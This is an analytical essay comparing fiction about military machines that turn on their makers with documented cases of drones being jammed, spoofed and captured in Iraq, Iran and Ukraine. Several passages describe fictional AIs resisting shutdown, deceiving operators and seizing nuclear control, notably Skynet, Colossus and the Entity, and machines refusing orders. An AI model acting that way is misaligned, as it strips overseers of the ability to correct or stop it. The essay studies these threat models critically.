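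In *RoboCop* (1987), a company executive demonstrates ED-209, a heavily armed police robot that he also expects to sell to the military. In Filmsite's account, a junior executive points a pistol at the robot, which gives him twenty seconds to put it down. He throws the gun away, but the countdown continues and the robot shoots him dead. The technicians can't shut it down in time.

ED-209's orders are sensible enough, since it should fire only on an armed suspect who refuses to disarm, but it doesn't register that the man has surrendered. Better sensors or recognition software might have saved him, whereas better sensors would have made Sheckley's watchbirds worse, because they would have found more "murders" to prevent. An army that responds to every accident by improving its weapons' vision will therefore fix faults like ED-209's but may worsen faults like the watchbirds'.

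### The people who write the rules

In Ken Liu's "In the Loop" (2014), a programmer has to decide what a drone should count as a target. The Chinese translation appeared eight months before the English version, according to the bibliography in Liu's *Short Fiction*, and its title means roughly "Algorithm for Killing the Enemy".

In *Out of the Loop*, Sara Deutch Schotland, who teaches law and literature at Georgetown University, examines the story. Its main character, Kyra, is the daughter of a drone operator who killed 3,251 people, became abusive and eventually took his own life. To spare others the guilt of killing, she joins Cyberdyne Systems, a defence contractor that shares its name with the company in the *Terminator* films. Her boss tells her that people hesitate or fire too soon, and that software trained on videos of good and bad past strikes will do better.

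Kyra works on an "ethical governor", a program meant to limit civilian deaths, and must assign a value to every life near a target. Americans get the highest value, allies come next, and poor local people get less. She objects to the ethnic profiling, and her boss answers that war means preferring one group's lives to another's. When the enemy begins recruiting children, she follows instructions and weakens the program's presumption against killing them. A drone then kills a boy with a mental disability who runs towards an American in a crowded market, probably out of curiosity.

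The drone misreads the boy, but the main fault is in the definition of the target, because Kyra changed the rule that would have protected him. No person has to approve the shot, so nobody gets a chance to stop it. The story is just outside the genre because the drone doesn't attack its own side, but it belongs beside the others because Liu shows the stage that Sheckley skips, when someone gives in to one reasonable-sounding request after another.

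### Would a person in the loop have saved the civilians?

Schotland compares Liu's story and "Collateral" (2014), another Watts story, with the law of war. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, attack only where it brings a military advantage, avoid civilian losses that are excessive compared with that advantage, and take all feasible precautions. Schotland doubts that a machine can make these judgements. For example, a pickup truck outside a supermarket is almost certainly civilian, but the same truck near a terrorist camp may be a lawful target. She concludes that the stories warn against weapons that obey perfectly, because a soldier's conscience can't intervene, and that people should stay in the loop. She thinks drones run purely by algorithm may increase the danger to civilians.

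"Collateral" gives this conclusion little support, because its weapon has a person of sorts in the loop. The operator, Nandita Becker, is a Canadian corporal whose body and brain the army has rebuilt with machinery. She kills eight students in a fishing boat after mistaking them for enemies. The army responds by putting her through simulated killings and then operating on her brain, which makes her 600 milliseconds faster and removes her guilt. She later murders a journalist to discredit the drone programme. Schotland sees Becker as standing between human and machine, and the story does show what an army might do to a soldier whose conscience slows her down.

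"In the Loop" fits better, since a person watching the market might have seen that the boy was only curious. But Kyra's father was in the loop for all 3,251 of his killings. Liu doesn't say how many of the dead were civilians, or how many the software would have spared, so we can't tell from the story whether human operators or the software would kill more civilians.

Watts's *Malak*, which Schotland doesn't discuss, is evidence against her, because in it a person in the loop protects civilians only if that person wants to. Azrael tries to spare the people around the medical tent, but its human commanders order the attack. When they let its refusals stand, the civilians live. Azrael also shoots wounded children without asking anyone, so Watts isn't making a case for trusting the machine.

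An author can make either side kill more, so such stories cannot show whether autonomous weapons would raise or lower civilian deaths. Schotland's argument that these weapons make it hard to hold anyone responsible is stronger. Becker's handlers and Kyra's boss tell them that the deaths weren't their fault. At the emergency meeting in *Watchbird*, one of the manufacturers says the whole thing was a government project and the government must take the blame. The government's representative replies that this need not concern them now, and orders the Hawks.

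## Stories in which the machines coordinate, multiply and rebel

In Sheckley's *Watchbird*, the government chooses to build the Hawks. In a story Philip K. Dick published three months later, underground factories design new weapons by themselves, and the soldiers who rely on those factories learn about the new models when the models start killing them.

People tend to call any such plot a robot uprising, whether the machines rebel or merely do harm through the combined effect of their actions. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the machines could do the same harm without knowing they had operators. Some fictional machines could destroy an army this way, just as locusts can strip a farm without knowing there is a farmer. Skynet couldn't, because it attacks people for the threat they pose to it.

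### Factories that nobody visits

*Second Variety* (Dick, 1953) is set in the sixth year of a war between the Soviet Union and an American-led United Nations force. The Soviet side was winning until the Americans released the claws, small metal spheres with spinning blades that home in on the warmth of living things. The claws attack anyone, and soldiers on the American side are protected only by a wrist tab, which gives off radiation that paralyses any claw nearby.

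Nobody designed the claws to recognise their own side. They are like mines that can chase people, and each soldier carries a switch that turns off the nearest ones.

In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety", robots called claws are built deep underground behind the Soviet lines, in factories that people keep well away from. Technicians on the Moon, where the American governments have taken refuge, worked on the early designs. Later the claws began to repair themselves, and the factories started producing types that nobody had ordered. On his way to meet the Russians, Major Joseph Hendricks sees a kind of robot he has never seen before disappear under some debris.

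The most dangerous types pass for human. One looks like a wounded soldier on a crutch, another like a small boy named David who carries a teddy bear. The Russians let one into a bunker out of pity, and it lets in the rest. Their lead lining blocks the radiation from the tabs, so these types kill Americans as well as Russians.

Dick doesn't explain how a factory came to use lead shielding. If each factory varied its designs and made more of whichever ones killed the most people, it would make more shielded claws, because they can hunt two armies instead of one. No machine would need to know what a tab is or want the Americans dead. The factory would need some record of which designs succeed, and Dick doesn't describe one. His claws do cut up their victims and carry the pieces away, but he never says why.

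The watchbirds' designers forgot to include a stop command. Dick's soldiers had one that worked for almost a year, but they let the factories redesign the machines, and the command didn't stop the new models.

The types also turn on one another. Hendricks meets Tasso, a young woman in Russian uniform, who shoots one of their companions and reveals him to be a machine. She has a powerful bomb that disables claws. Hendricks realises that she was a machine too only at the end, when several identical Tassos walk towards him. Before he dies, he takes slight comfort in realising that one factory designed the bomb to destroy machines made by the others.

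Tasso had told Hendricks that each variety came from a different factory and that they hardly communicated. That would explain a failure to cooperate, but not the bomb. Perhaps a machine that can fool a sentry also looks like a target to other machines. Dick isn't consistent about the rivalry, though, since a David, a Wounded Soldier and the Tassos all come for Hendricks together.

Tasso is a hard case for the distinction between coordination and rebellion. She lies to Hendricks for a day and a night, gets him to reveal a hidden rocket and the signal for the Moon Base, and leaves in the rocket. This takes foresight and a good understanding of people, but her aim is still the one the Americans gave the first claws. She tells Hendricks so: "They're doing what you Yanks designed them to do." Rudi, a Polish soldier, agrees that the claws are only machines with a job. Hendricks wonders whether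 they are a new species whose real abilities will appear when there is nobody left to kill. Most of the evidence favours Rudi, though Tasso does stop to admire the workmanship of her pistol and of the rocket, which no claw needs to do.

### When the metal runs out

*Second Variety* doesn't explain where the factories get their metal, but Dick's later story "Autofac" (1955; text online at Fandom) centres on supplies. Automatic factories built to supply people during a world war keep running after the war. They deliver food, clothes and razor blades to the survivors, and are using up the planet's minerals to do it.

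These factories are set to shut down when their output merely duplicates what people produce for themselves. But the factories control all the equipment, so people can't produce anything, and this condition is never met. The experts who could have changed it died in the war.

A settler named O'Neill tries to confuse the factory by complaining that its milk is "pizzled", a word he has made up. The factory sends a talking machine to ask what he means. The machine listens to his plea for the factory to shut down and explains why it can't. The settlers smash the machine, and an identical one comes in through the door.

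O'Neill then tries to start a fight between two factories. Machines from different factories normally ignore each other, but Detroit and Pittsburgh are both short of tungsten, so he piles up all the tungsten the settlements can find at a spot within reach of both. When Pittsburgh's machines start to carry it off, Detroit's ram them. Soon both factories are sending guns and looking for allies, and they suspend all deliveries. Thirteen months later the factories are wrecks, and the settlers are weaving their own cloth and hammering out tools by hand. In a sealed level below the ruins, some machinery is still running and making metal seeds that will grow into new factories.

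The factories in "Autofac" are programmed to get raw materials, not to go to war, but they fight when two of them need the same heap. Engineers call this emergent behaviour. O'Neill can exploit it more easily than he could a rebellion, because he can predict what a factory short of tungsten will do without guessing its attitude towards him. The story is just outside the genre because the factories never target anyone, although they ruin people's lives by first supplying everything and then stopping.

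The Polish writer Stanisław Lem took competition between machines much further in *The Invincible* (1964). A spaceship's crew lands on a planet to find out what killed an earlier expedition. The crew's best theory is that aliens left robots there millions of years ago, and that the robots competed until only the smallest survived. The survivors are metal "flies" powered by sunlight. A single fly is harmless, but when disturbed, the flies gather in clouds and produce magnetic fields strong enough to wipe the memory of a person or a computer.

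Dick's machines become more human as they improve, while Lem's become smaller and less intelligent. Lem's version seems the better guess for a long contest over energy and metal, because every unnecessary part uses up some of both. A robot disguised as a child, like Dick's David, is worth building only while there are suspicious soldiers it must trick into letting it in.

The Cyclops, the crew's most powerful armed machine, belongs to the genre, but the flies don't, because they were never on the humans' side. The crew send the Cyclops to fight the cloud, which scrambles its electronic brain. It then turns on its own side, and the crew have to destroy it.

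### Ants, swarms and a missing back door

A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate among themselves without a person steering each one. In Daniel Suarez's thriller *Kill Decision* (2012), Linda McKinney, a biologist who studies weaver ants, discovers that someone has used her model of their behaviour to program armed drones. Weaver ants have no commander. An ant that finds an intruder releases a chemical that attracts other ants, which release more of it as they join the attack. Suarez's drones use chemical markers in much the same way.

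The method needs only cheap sensors and a few rules, and there are no transmitted orders for an enemy to jam. It also hides who launched the drones, so in the novel nobody can tell who is bombing targets in the United States. The drones do what the conspirators behind them want, so the book belongs here for its mechanism rather than its plot. An obvious weakness of the mechanism is that a chemical mark works no matter who leaves it. If the drones attack anything that carries the mark, someone could splash it on the ship that launched them.

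In the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), by the Dutch studio Guerrilla, the player explores a far future and gradually learns how a swarm of military robots ended civilisation in the 2060s. The robots, sold by a company run by Ted Faro, could take over enemy machines, build more of themselves and, in an emergency, turn plants and animals into fuel. After an unexplained fault, one customer's swarm stopped responding to commands. Faro had advertised the robots as impossible to hack and had left no back door, so his own engineers couldn't break into them either. Within about a year and a half, the swarm had consumed almost everything alive.

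Each of these features would have made sense to a buyer. An army wants weapons that don't need fuel convoys, that replace their own losses and that an enemy can't hijack. Together, the features left Faro with no supplies to cut off and no way to order the machines to stop.

After Faro's swarm lost contact, it kept fighting, refueling and multiplying, all of which it could already do, so the story doesn't require it to have rebelled. Elisabet Sobeck, the scientist who devises a response, never tries to reason with the swarm. She builds an AI that will take decades to crack the shutdown codes, finishing long after everyone is dead, and then restart life.

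### Robots with something to resent

In the 1923 English version of Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the Robots are made of artificial flesh. Their designer left out everything that doesn't help with work, including feelings. Harry Domin, the factory manager, has a revolver in his pocket when he jokes that it would be easier to make bolts and screws rebel.

People armed the Robots in stages. After American workers rose up and smashed Robots, other people gave the Robots guns to use against the workers. Governments then made them into soldiers and fought many wars with them. A newspaper in the second act reports that Robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory. This is the worst killing up to this point, and the Robots were evidently following their commander's orders. The same newspaper reports that Robots at Le Havre have formed an organisation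 and issued a manifesto to all other Robots.

The Robots' motive for rebelling comes from the kindness of Domin's wife, Helena. She wanted them to be more like people, and the factory's chief physiologist, Dr Gall, secretly altered the formula for a few hundred of them. One of these, Radius, who works in the library, smashes some statues, refuses to work and tells Helena that he wants to be "master over people". Gall pricks him with a needle, threatens him with the stamping mill, where the factory grinds up faulty Robots, and finds that his heart is racing with fear. A strict rule requires any Robot who has had such an attack to go to the mill, but Helena gets Radius an exemption.

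In Čapek's play, a few hundred rebels lead millions of Robots who want nothing. Čapek doesn't say why the others follow, but it may be because workers who do whatever they are told will take orders from a Robot as well as from a man. Domin thinks of a way to prevent a united revolt only after it has begun. He would build a separate factory in each country, making Robots of different colours and languages who would hate one another. Dick's rival factories accidentally divide the claws in roughly this way, but the division doesn't save Hendricks.

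The Robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* win their revolt and then discover that they can't reproduce. Even the best last only about twenty years. Helena has burned the formula for making them, and the Robots have killed everyone who might have reconstructed it. They spared only the architect Alquist, because he works with his hands. Čapek ends the play with hope for the future, as two of Gall's Robots fall in love, but the revolt itself leaves the rebels with no way to replace themselves.

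### Computers that control the missiles

A machine that already controls nuclear weapons can rebel without an army. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the United States gives control of its missiles to a computer that nobody can reach or tamper with, to deter attack. Colossus detects a similar Soviet computer, Guardian, and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. In the film, technicians then try to disarm the warheads one by one during routine maintenance. Colossus lets them think they are succeeding, then blows up two missiles in their silos.

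Colossus was built to prevent war, and it decides that the surest way is to rule. This could be read as taking an order too far, but it is also rebellion, because Colossus knows that its makers object and threatens and kills them to get its way. Its makers also disabled their own stop command by protecting the computer against everyone, including themselves.

In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains Skynet's rebellion to Sarah Connor in only a few lines while they hide. Barsh's *I Remember When Terminator Was Just a Movie* (2026) quotes his description of new defence computers "hooked into everything" and "trusted to run it all". Reese says the system became intelligent and saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side. According to Reason's *The Terminator* (2024), Skynet attacks first with nuclear weapons and then with an army.

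*Terminator 2* (1991) explains why and how Skynet attacks. Skynet's operators see how fast it is learning, panic and try to turn it off. It then launches missiles at Russia, because it knows that the Russian reply will kill its enemies at home. Skynet needs only enough weapons to start a war that people had already prepared.

US officials have said that AI will never make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the technology site Stuff. If they keep to that, a system like Skynet could not launch a nuclear attack on its own. It could still try to deceive the people who decide, for example with a false warning of attack.

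The story is harder to believe after the war. Civic Imagination's *SkyNet* lists some military production among the tasks people entrusted to Skynet, so it may have had a few factories. But those factories would need electricity, steel, chips and spare parts, and Skynet has just killed most of the people who supplied them. The only human labour Reese mentions is in camps, where prisoners load corpses. Colossus avoids the problem by keeping people alive and putting them to work. In the film, it orders them to build a bigger computer on Crete.

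In *Robopocalypse* (2011), by Daniel H. Wilson, who trained as a roboticist, the rebel AI takes over machines that people already use. Archos, an AI in a laboratory, kills its creator, a scientist who had already destroyed thirteen earlier versions. It then spreads a virus through cars, household robots and military machines, and waits to attack. Before the main attack, an American peacekeeping robot in Afghanistan goes on a killing spree, but nobody recognizes it as a warning. Archos thinks humanity has served its purpose by creating it, and it wants to study life without human interference.

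The virus makes this partly a story about captured machines, since most of them are not hostile themselves and Archos has to keep controlling them. When some of its humanoid robots break free, they join the humans. In the first Terminator film, by contrast, every machine shares Skynet's aim.

### Rebels that lie

In several recent films, the rebel machine has fewer soldiers and is better at deceiving people. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity, which began as a cyberweapon, fills the internet with falsehoods until nobody can trust what they see. It takes over the missiles of one nuclear power after another, and the American president has to decide whether to attack the other countries before it gets her missiles too. The Entity plans to survive in a protected data vault in South Africa, and the heroes use the vault to trap it.

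The vault makes the Entity's plan more convincing than Skynet's, since it gives the Entity somewhere to keep running after a nuclear war. The break-ins are less convincing, because each country has its own weapons, codes and chain of command, and the Entity gets through all of them in days. James Cameron had suggested an easier method in a 2022 BBC interview, saying that Skynet would only have to fake videos of people, turn them against each other and let them do the rest.

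In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), an android called AMELIA, built for the American military from stolen plans, kills the man she was sent to rescue. A campaigner for AI regulation is controlling her to frighten governments into acting, but at first everyone assumes she has rebelled. She breaks free of him only near the end. Investigators of a real attack could also mistake a weapon under someone else's control for one that had rebelled, because the two may look identical from outside.

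### The machine that refuses to kill

Robert Mason, who flew helicopters in the Vietnam War, wrote about a more sympathetic rebel in *Weapon* (1989). Solo, a robot that the American military built to be an ideal soldier, refuses to kill and escapes. With the military hunting it, Solo hides in a Nicaraguan village and protects the people there from attack.

Solo's motive is kind, but it is a rebel in the full sense because nobody gave it permission to refuse attacks. Azrael, the drone in Watts's *Malak*, also refuses them, but its engineers allowed it to. Solo needs most of the abilities that make Skynet dangerous, since it has to understand an order, judge it, disobey it and avoid being switched off. Readers take its side because they agree with its judgement.

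*Tron: Ares* (2025) contrasts a machine that rebels with one that obeys. Julian Dillinger, who runs a technology company, offers military buyers a digital soldier named Ares that he can print as a physical body and replace when it is destroyed. Ares refuses an order that would mean killing a woman, and helps her escape. Dillinger then sends another program, Athena, with orders to do whatever it takes, and she obeys so completely that she kills his mother for getting in the way. The printed bodies fall apart after 29 minutes, which limits the harm either program can do, and the plot is largely a race to remove this limit.

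An army that wants soldiers like Ares without the risk of one like Skynet would have to know in advance which orders the machine will refuse. Researchers now test real AI systems for disobedience, but Mason and the makers of *Tron: Ares* settle that question by making their machines good. A machine that only refuses to fire is safer than one that attacks its own side, unless someone's life depends on it firing.

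### What the machines would need

The plots differ most in what the machines must be able to do once they have turned.

| Story | Making more machines | Energy | Shared aims | Deception | Nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Second Variety* | Essential | Not explained | Same prey, rival factories | Essential | Not needed |
| "Autofac" | Essential | Not explained | None between factories | Minor | Not needed |
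| *The Invincible* | Essential | Sunlight | Simple rules are enough | Not needed | Not needed |
| *Kill Decision* | People build them | People supply it | Simple rules are enough | By the people who launch them | Not needed |
| *Horizon Zero Dawn* | Essential | Plants and animals | One swarm | Not needed | Not needed |
| *R.U.R.* | They can't, and it dooms them | Not explained | A few hundred leaders | Minor | Not needed |
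| *Colossus* | People work for it | Protected supply | Alliance with Guardian | Useful | Essential |
| *The Terminator* | Essential after the war | Not explained | One network commands all | Used to find targets | Essential |
| *Robopocalypse* | Needed later | Existing supplies at first | Forced by a virus | Essential | Not needed |
| *The Final Reckoning* | Not needed | Protected vault | A single AI | Essential | Essential |

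Machines without a plan need large numbers, so these stories depend on self-manufacture, the hardest item in the table. Factories that assemble drones are common, but one that also mined and refined the ore and made the chips would have to replace thousands of suppliers. Only "Autofac" and *Horizon Zero Dawn* emphasize this. A human force could attack such a system through its supplies, as O'Neill does in "Autofac".

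Rebels can get by with much less machinery if people give them the right access, but they must understand their operators and their own position far better than any claw or fly does. The more people they kill, the more work they have to do themselves. Colossus needs the least machinery. It needs no robots, only missiles, a protected power supply and a population that fears it.

### The Terminator films as criticism of the arms business

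In a chapter in the collection by Bächle and Bareis, Teresa Heffernan opposes literal readings of the *Terminator* films. Heffernan thinks their target is the alliance of the military, the technology industry and the government that pays them both, so questions about Skynet's factories miss the point. The Los Angeles of 1984 already resembles the ruined city of 2029, with homeless people in the alleys, rubbish in the streets and shops so full of guns that the Terminator can easily arm itself. In *Terminator 2*, a military command funds Cyberdyne, the company whose processor becomes Skynet. Sarah tells the company's chief engineer that men like him built the hydrogen bomb. *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) adds refugees, cages and border surveillance.

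Heffernan also emphasizes the message Sarah receives from her future son, that there is no fate. This contradicts technology companies, which present AI as the inevitable future of war. On this reading, the Terminator, which feels no pity and can't be reasoned with, represents the system that would build it.

Heffernan reads *R.U.R.* in the same way, and the evidence for this reading is good. Helena at first mistakes the factory's directors for Robots. Čapek wrote in 1923 that industry had to keep producing Robots because they were a war industry, and that it controlled the people who thought they were its masters. In the play, universities beg the company to limit production, while governments demand more Robots for their armies and the shareholders refuse to slow down.

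The films weaken their criticism of the arms trade, though, by making weapons so appealing. Brians (1995), in *Terminator vs. Terminator*, argued that they glorify the violence they condemn. Heffernan's reading can still be right, since a film may attack an industry and still glamorize its products, but the glamour makes the message less clear than the chapter suggests.

The claim that the films never present their machines as intelligent is weaker. Reese's "not too bright" refers to the flying and crawling machines that hunt survivors, while he describes Skynet as a new order of intelligence. The Terminator also shows intelligence when it imitates the voice of Sarah's mother on the telephone and, as Booker Horror's *The Terminator* recounts, gets Sarah to give it the number of the place where she is hiding. Heffernan mentions the imitation as an example of the dangers of deceptive machines.

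Heffernan is right that Skynet's awakening matters less than its fame suggests. McInnes (2019) points out in *The Future of War* that Skynet gets little more than a passing reference before the third film. If the defence network launched its missiles because of a false alarm instead of an awakening, the story would still have its nuclear war and its criticism of the people who connected the network to everything. It would lose the rest of its plot, because a faulty alarm system wouldn't build an army afterwards or send a killer back in time to protect itself.

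In the literal premise, people hand their weapons to a system they don't fully understand, and the system then decides to destroy them. Heffernan's reading explains the first part well but not the second, which the films never explain either. *Dark Fate* suggests that Cameron, who worked on the story, cared more about the first part. In that film, Sarah has prevented Skynet, but somebody builds another AI, called Legion, for cyberwarfare, and it also turns on humanity.

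## Real cases of drones jammed, captured and turned around

Armies and militias have been interfering with one another's drones since at least the 2000s, so we can compare stories about captured machines with a long record of real cases. Much of that record comes from combatants, who tend to announce their successes and say less about their losses.

A fictional hijacker usually gets everything at once. Real ones tend to get part of the way, and a scale of five steps helps to show how far:

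1. Signal blocked. The attacker drowns out a radio signal that the drone relies on, either the link to its operator or the satellite signals it navigates by. This is jamming.
2. Position falsified. The attacker sends false satellite signals, so the drone miscalculates where it is and corrects its course in the wrong direction. This is one kind of spoofing. The drone is still trying to carry out its owner's orders.
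3. Control link seized. The drone accepts the attacker's commands as if they came from its operator.
4. Hardware recovered and reused. Someone picks up a drone that has landed or crashed, then repairs it or strips it for parts.
5. Software altered so that the weapon attacks its owner.

The scale ranks what the attacker gains, but attackers can skip steps. For example, anyone who finds a crashed drone starts at step 4.

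### Insurgents watch the video

In December 2009, Gorman, Dreazen and Cole (2009), in *Insurgents hack U.S. drones*, a Wall Street Journal story, reported that militants in Iraq had used $26 software to pick up live video from American Predator drones. The link that carried the video was unprotected. (August Cole, one of the three reporters, later co-wrote *Ghost Fleet*.)

The insurgents only received a broadcast, which changes nothing on the aircraft, so this case doesn't reach even the first step. According to HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says*, a senior defence official said there was no evidence that the militants could jam or take control of the drones. The Pentagon had an interest in saying so, but a stolen Predator firing on American troops would have been hard to hide.

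In *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), a security researcher at Columbia University suggested three reasons why drone video lacked encryption: video was hard to encrypt when engineers designed the Predator, managing the secret keys would have been a nuisance, and encryption cost money. De Luce (2009), in *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones*, relayed a report that the military knew of the risk of interception by 2004, when senior officials dismissed it.

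### Iran's captured Sentinel

In December 2011, Iran got hold of an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth drone that the CIA was using for surveillance. It had only minor damage. How Iran got it is still disputed.

In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed Iranian engineer said that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot. According to the engineer, they then fed it false GPS coordinates, so it landed in Iran as if it had reached its base in Afghanistan. If this account is correct, they combined the first two steps of the scale and did not need to seize the control link.

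A senior American official called this "ludicrous" in Fox News' *Iran hijacked spy drone with GPS hack?*, and other officials insisted that neither weapons nor technology had brought the drone down. Several American specialists were also sceptical, saying in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* that Iran would have had to overcome at least three major technical hurdles. WIRED's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) called the feat much harder than the Iranians implied but not implausible.

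Neither government is a reliable source on how Iran got the drone. Iran wanted credit for defeating a secret aircraft, and its version rests on one anonymous engineer. The United States had reason to deny that anyone could mislead its drones, and it never gave a full alternative explanation. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* pointed out that neither the CIA nor the Defense Department had explained how Iran got the aircraft intact. If the drone malfunctioned, Iran only collected it.

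### A trial in New Mexico

The Sentinel affair made researchers at the University of Texas worry about civilian drones, which Congress wanted to allow into American airspace by 2015. On 19 June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his team tested a spoofing device on a drone at White Sands, New Mexico, in front of sceptical officials from the Department of Homeland Security. The device had cost less than $1,000 to build, according to Marine Corps Times' *School 'Spoofs' Drone, Warns of Hijackings* (2012).

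*Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, describes how the team sent a signal from half a mile away to the university's own small helicopter drone. The signal made its GPS receiver report that the drone was climbing, so the autopilot dived to compensate. According to AIN's *US investigating spoofing* (2012), someone used the manual override to stop the descent ten feet above the ground.

That rescue shows the difference between falsifying a drone's position and seizing its controls. The Texas team could make the helicopter move, but its operator still had a working link and could take over. The trial also doesn't settle the argument about the Sentinel, because the helicopter relied on unencrypted civil GPS, while military aircraft can use encrypted signals.

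### Lost drones over Ukraine

Jamming and spoofing have become daily work in the war in Ukraine. For *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) visited a Ukrainian jamming unit whose commander goes by the call sign "Secret". He compares a drone's radio link to a song that his unit has to make impossible to follow by playing something louder or something similar over it. Depending on their programming, some jammed drones fly on and others turn back to the last place where they had a good signal.

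Ukraine has used false navigation signals, known as spoofing, mostly against Russia's Shahed drones, long-range attack drones of Iranian design that fly to coordinates set before launch. On 2 October 2024, Ukraine recorded 23 of 105 Russian drones as "lost", meaning that they weren't shot down but didn't reach their targets. Two months later, the figure was 50 of 110. *Lost and spoofed* (Vakulina, 2024) gives these figures and cites John Hardie, an analyst at an American think tank. Hardie said that Russia had fitted the drones with a receiver that resists jamming, but that spoofing is subtler because the false position changes gradually and leads the drone off course.

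The "lost" figures come from Ukraine, which benefits from looking well defended. They also include decoys, some little more than foam and a motor. But an independent group, the Belarusian Hajun Project, counted drones entering Belarus and found a similar rise: 9 in July 2024, 12 in August, 27 in September, 49 in October and 151 in November. Belarus is Russia's ally and did not want to publicise this. The authorities detained a homeowner whose security camera had filmed a crash, so the group thinks its information on crashes is incomplete.

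One Shahed turned round completely and hit a high-rise in the Russian city of Belgorod, Kyiv Post reported in late 2024. Of the known spoofing cases, this is the closest to a weapon attacking its own side, and it doesn't look as if anyone aimed the drone. Oleh Katkov, a Ukrainian defence analyst, told the paper that a Shahed without a satellite signal follows its compass and drifts with the wind by up to five kilometres in every hundred. That makes it a danger to whatever is underneath. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, likewise says that electronic warfare can't direct a Shahed to a particular area.

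By October 2026 Ukraine was also using false signals against missiles. *烏克蘭「夜間守望」Lima誘騙俄飛彈轉向 基輔導航定位成「秘魯」*, by the Taiwanese reporter 吳 (2026), summarises a Wall Street Journal story about a Ukrainian system called Lima, which reportedly sent two missiles aimed at government buildings in Kyiv into the Dnipro river. While it was running, phones in the city showed their owners in Peru. Much of this account came from the unit that operates Lima. Russia's response lends it some support, since armies don't usually spend money on countering something that doesn't work, and Russia has fitted some of its missiles and drones with antennas that resist interference, going from 4 elements to as many as 32.

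### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states

Ukrainian drones have gone astray too. On 25 March 2026, a Ukrainian drone hit the chimney of a power plant in Estonia during strikes on Russian ports near St Petersburg. By early December, Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days, and six had come down in the country, according to Estonia's defence minister in Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026).

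Explanations for the flights differ by source. European Pravda's *Ukraine apologises for drones entering Baltic states' airspace* (2026) reported that Ukraine had apologised and that its foreign ministry said Russian electronic warfare had pushed the drones off course "in some cases". A day later, the foreign minister cited intelligence that Russia had redirected the drones on purpose to cause trouble between Ukraine and its allies, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia redirected Ukrainian drones toward Finland, Baltic states, Ukraine says* (2026). Janes's *Russia very unlikely to escalate after Ukraine uses NATO airspace* described the same flights as Ukraine using NATO territory.

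Ukraine would prefer its allies to blame Russia. The Estonian minister was more cautious, listing both Russian interference and mistakes in setting the routes as possible causes. He also said that nothing in the wreckage suggested Ukraine had planned to fly through Estonia. Interference probably explains some of these flights, but Ukraine hasn't published the evidence needed to show that Russia deliberately steered the drones. A jammer that only blocks a drone's navigation near the border could cause the same crash.

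### Taking over the controls

There is much less evidence for the third step, and what there is falls well short of what happens in *Iron Man 2* or *24*. "Secret" says his unit has sent Russian drones false commands "while pretending to be the original operator". For a time, one such command made drones drop their connection and look for a new one, and they crashed when they didn't find one.

The drone therefore briefly acted on commands from the enemy. That was enough to bring it down, but nobody on the Ukrainian side was flying it, looking through its camera or choosing a target. In Espreso's *Ukrainian militaries land and reprogram Russian FPV drones*, a spokesman for a Ukrainian brigade claimed that Ukrainian troops also land Russian FPV drones, which are small attack drones that a pilot flies through a video feed, then reprogram them and send them back carrying explosives. Even by his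 account, the troops reprogram the drones after landing them, not in flight.

There is no public evidence that anyone has seized an armed drone in the air and immediately fired its weapons at its owner, so this premise remains "not shown" on the scale used to grade the stories. A side that could do this might keep it secret, but it would be hard to do often without the victims noticing.

### Captured drones go back to war

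The best-documented way to turn a drone against its owner is to recover it from the ground and repair it. Russian troops do this with the Vampire, a heavy six-rotor Ukrainian bomber drone they call "Baba Yaga", after the witch in Slavic folk tales.

In *Что вообще происходит* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper Российская газета, a Russian technician with the call sign "Voron" said that his side had restored more than 170 Ukrainian Vampire drones in the year and a half since January 2025. He also described an intercepted radio conversation in which Ukrainian soldiers couldn't understand why their own Vampire was dropping anti-tank mines on them.

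The number is one soldier's claim, passed on by state media, and the radio conversation is suspiciously good propaganda. But Ukrainian media also confirm that Russia repairs captured drones, because it suits Ukraine to present the repairs as a sign of shortage, while Russia presents them as ingenuity. Levytska (2026), in *Russians are repairing captured Ukrainian Vampire drones*, reported for a Ukrainian outlet that Russia was doing this because it couldn't build enough heavy drones of its own. She cites a Canadian analyst of public sources who found Russian businesses offering a catalogue of 3D-printed spare parts.

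Some of the work involves software. Levytska's report says that Russian workshops fix navigation, flight stability and control channels, among other things. Lenta.ru's *Украинские дроны «Баба Яга» перепрошили и выпустили против ВСУ* (2026), a Russian report, says that technicians load new software so that Russian pilots can fly the drones. One regiment's workshop takes in 20 to 30 drones a week, including damaged Russian ones. Other captured drones are used only for parts. Litnarovych's *Russia Is Running Low on Drone Parts* cites a Russian officer's claim that one laboratory builds 300 to 400 small attack drones from such parts every 15 days.

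The real cases do reach the fifth step, but in a rather ordinary sense. Russian technicians alter a Ukrainian weapon's software, and a Russian pilot then uses it to bomb Ukrainians, much as a soldier might fire a captured gun. In the stories, the owners still trust the machine when it turns on them. In none of these cases did the owner launch a weapon without knowing that an enemy had changed its targets. None of them involves a disloyal colleague either, so Montag's theory about the Mechanical Hound is still graded "not shown".

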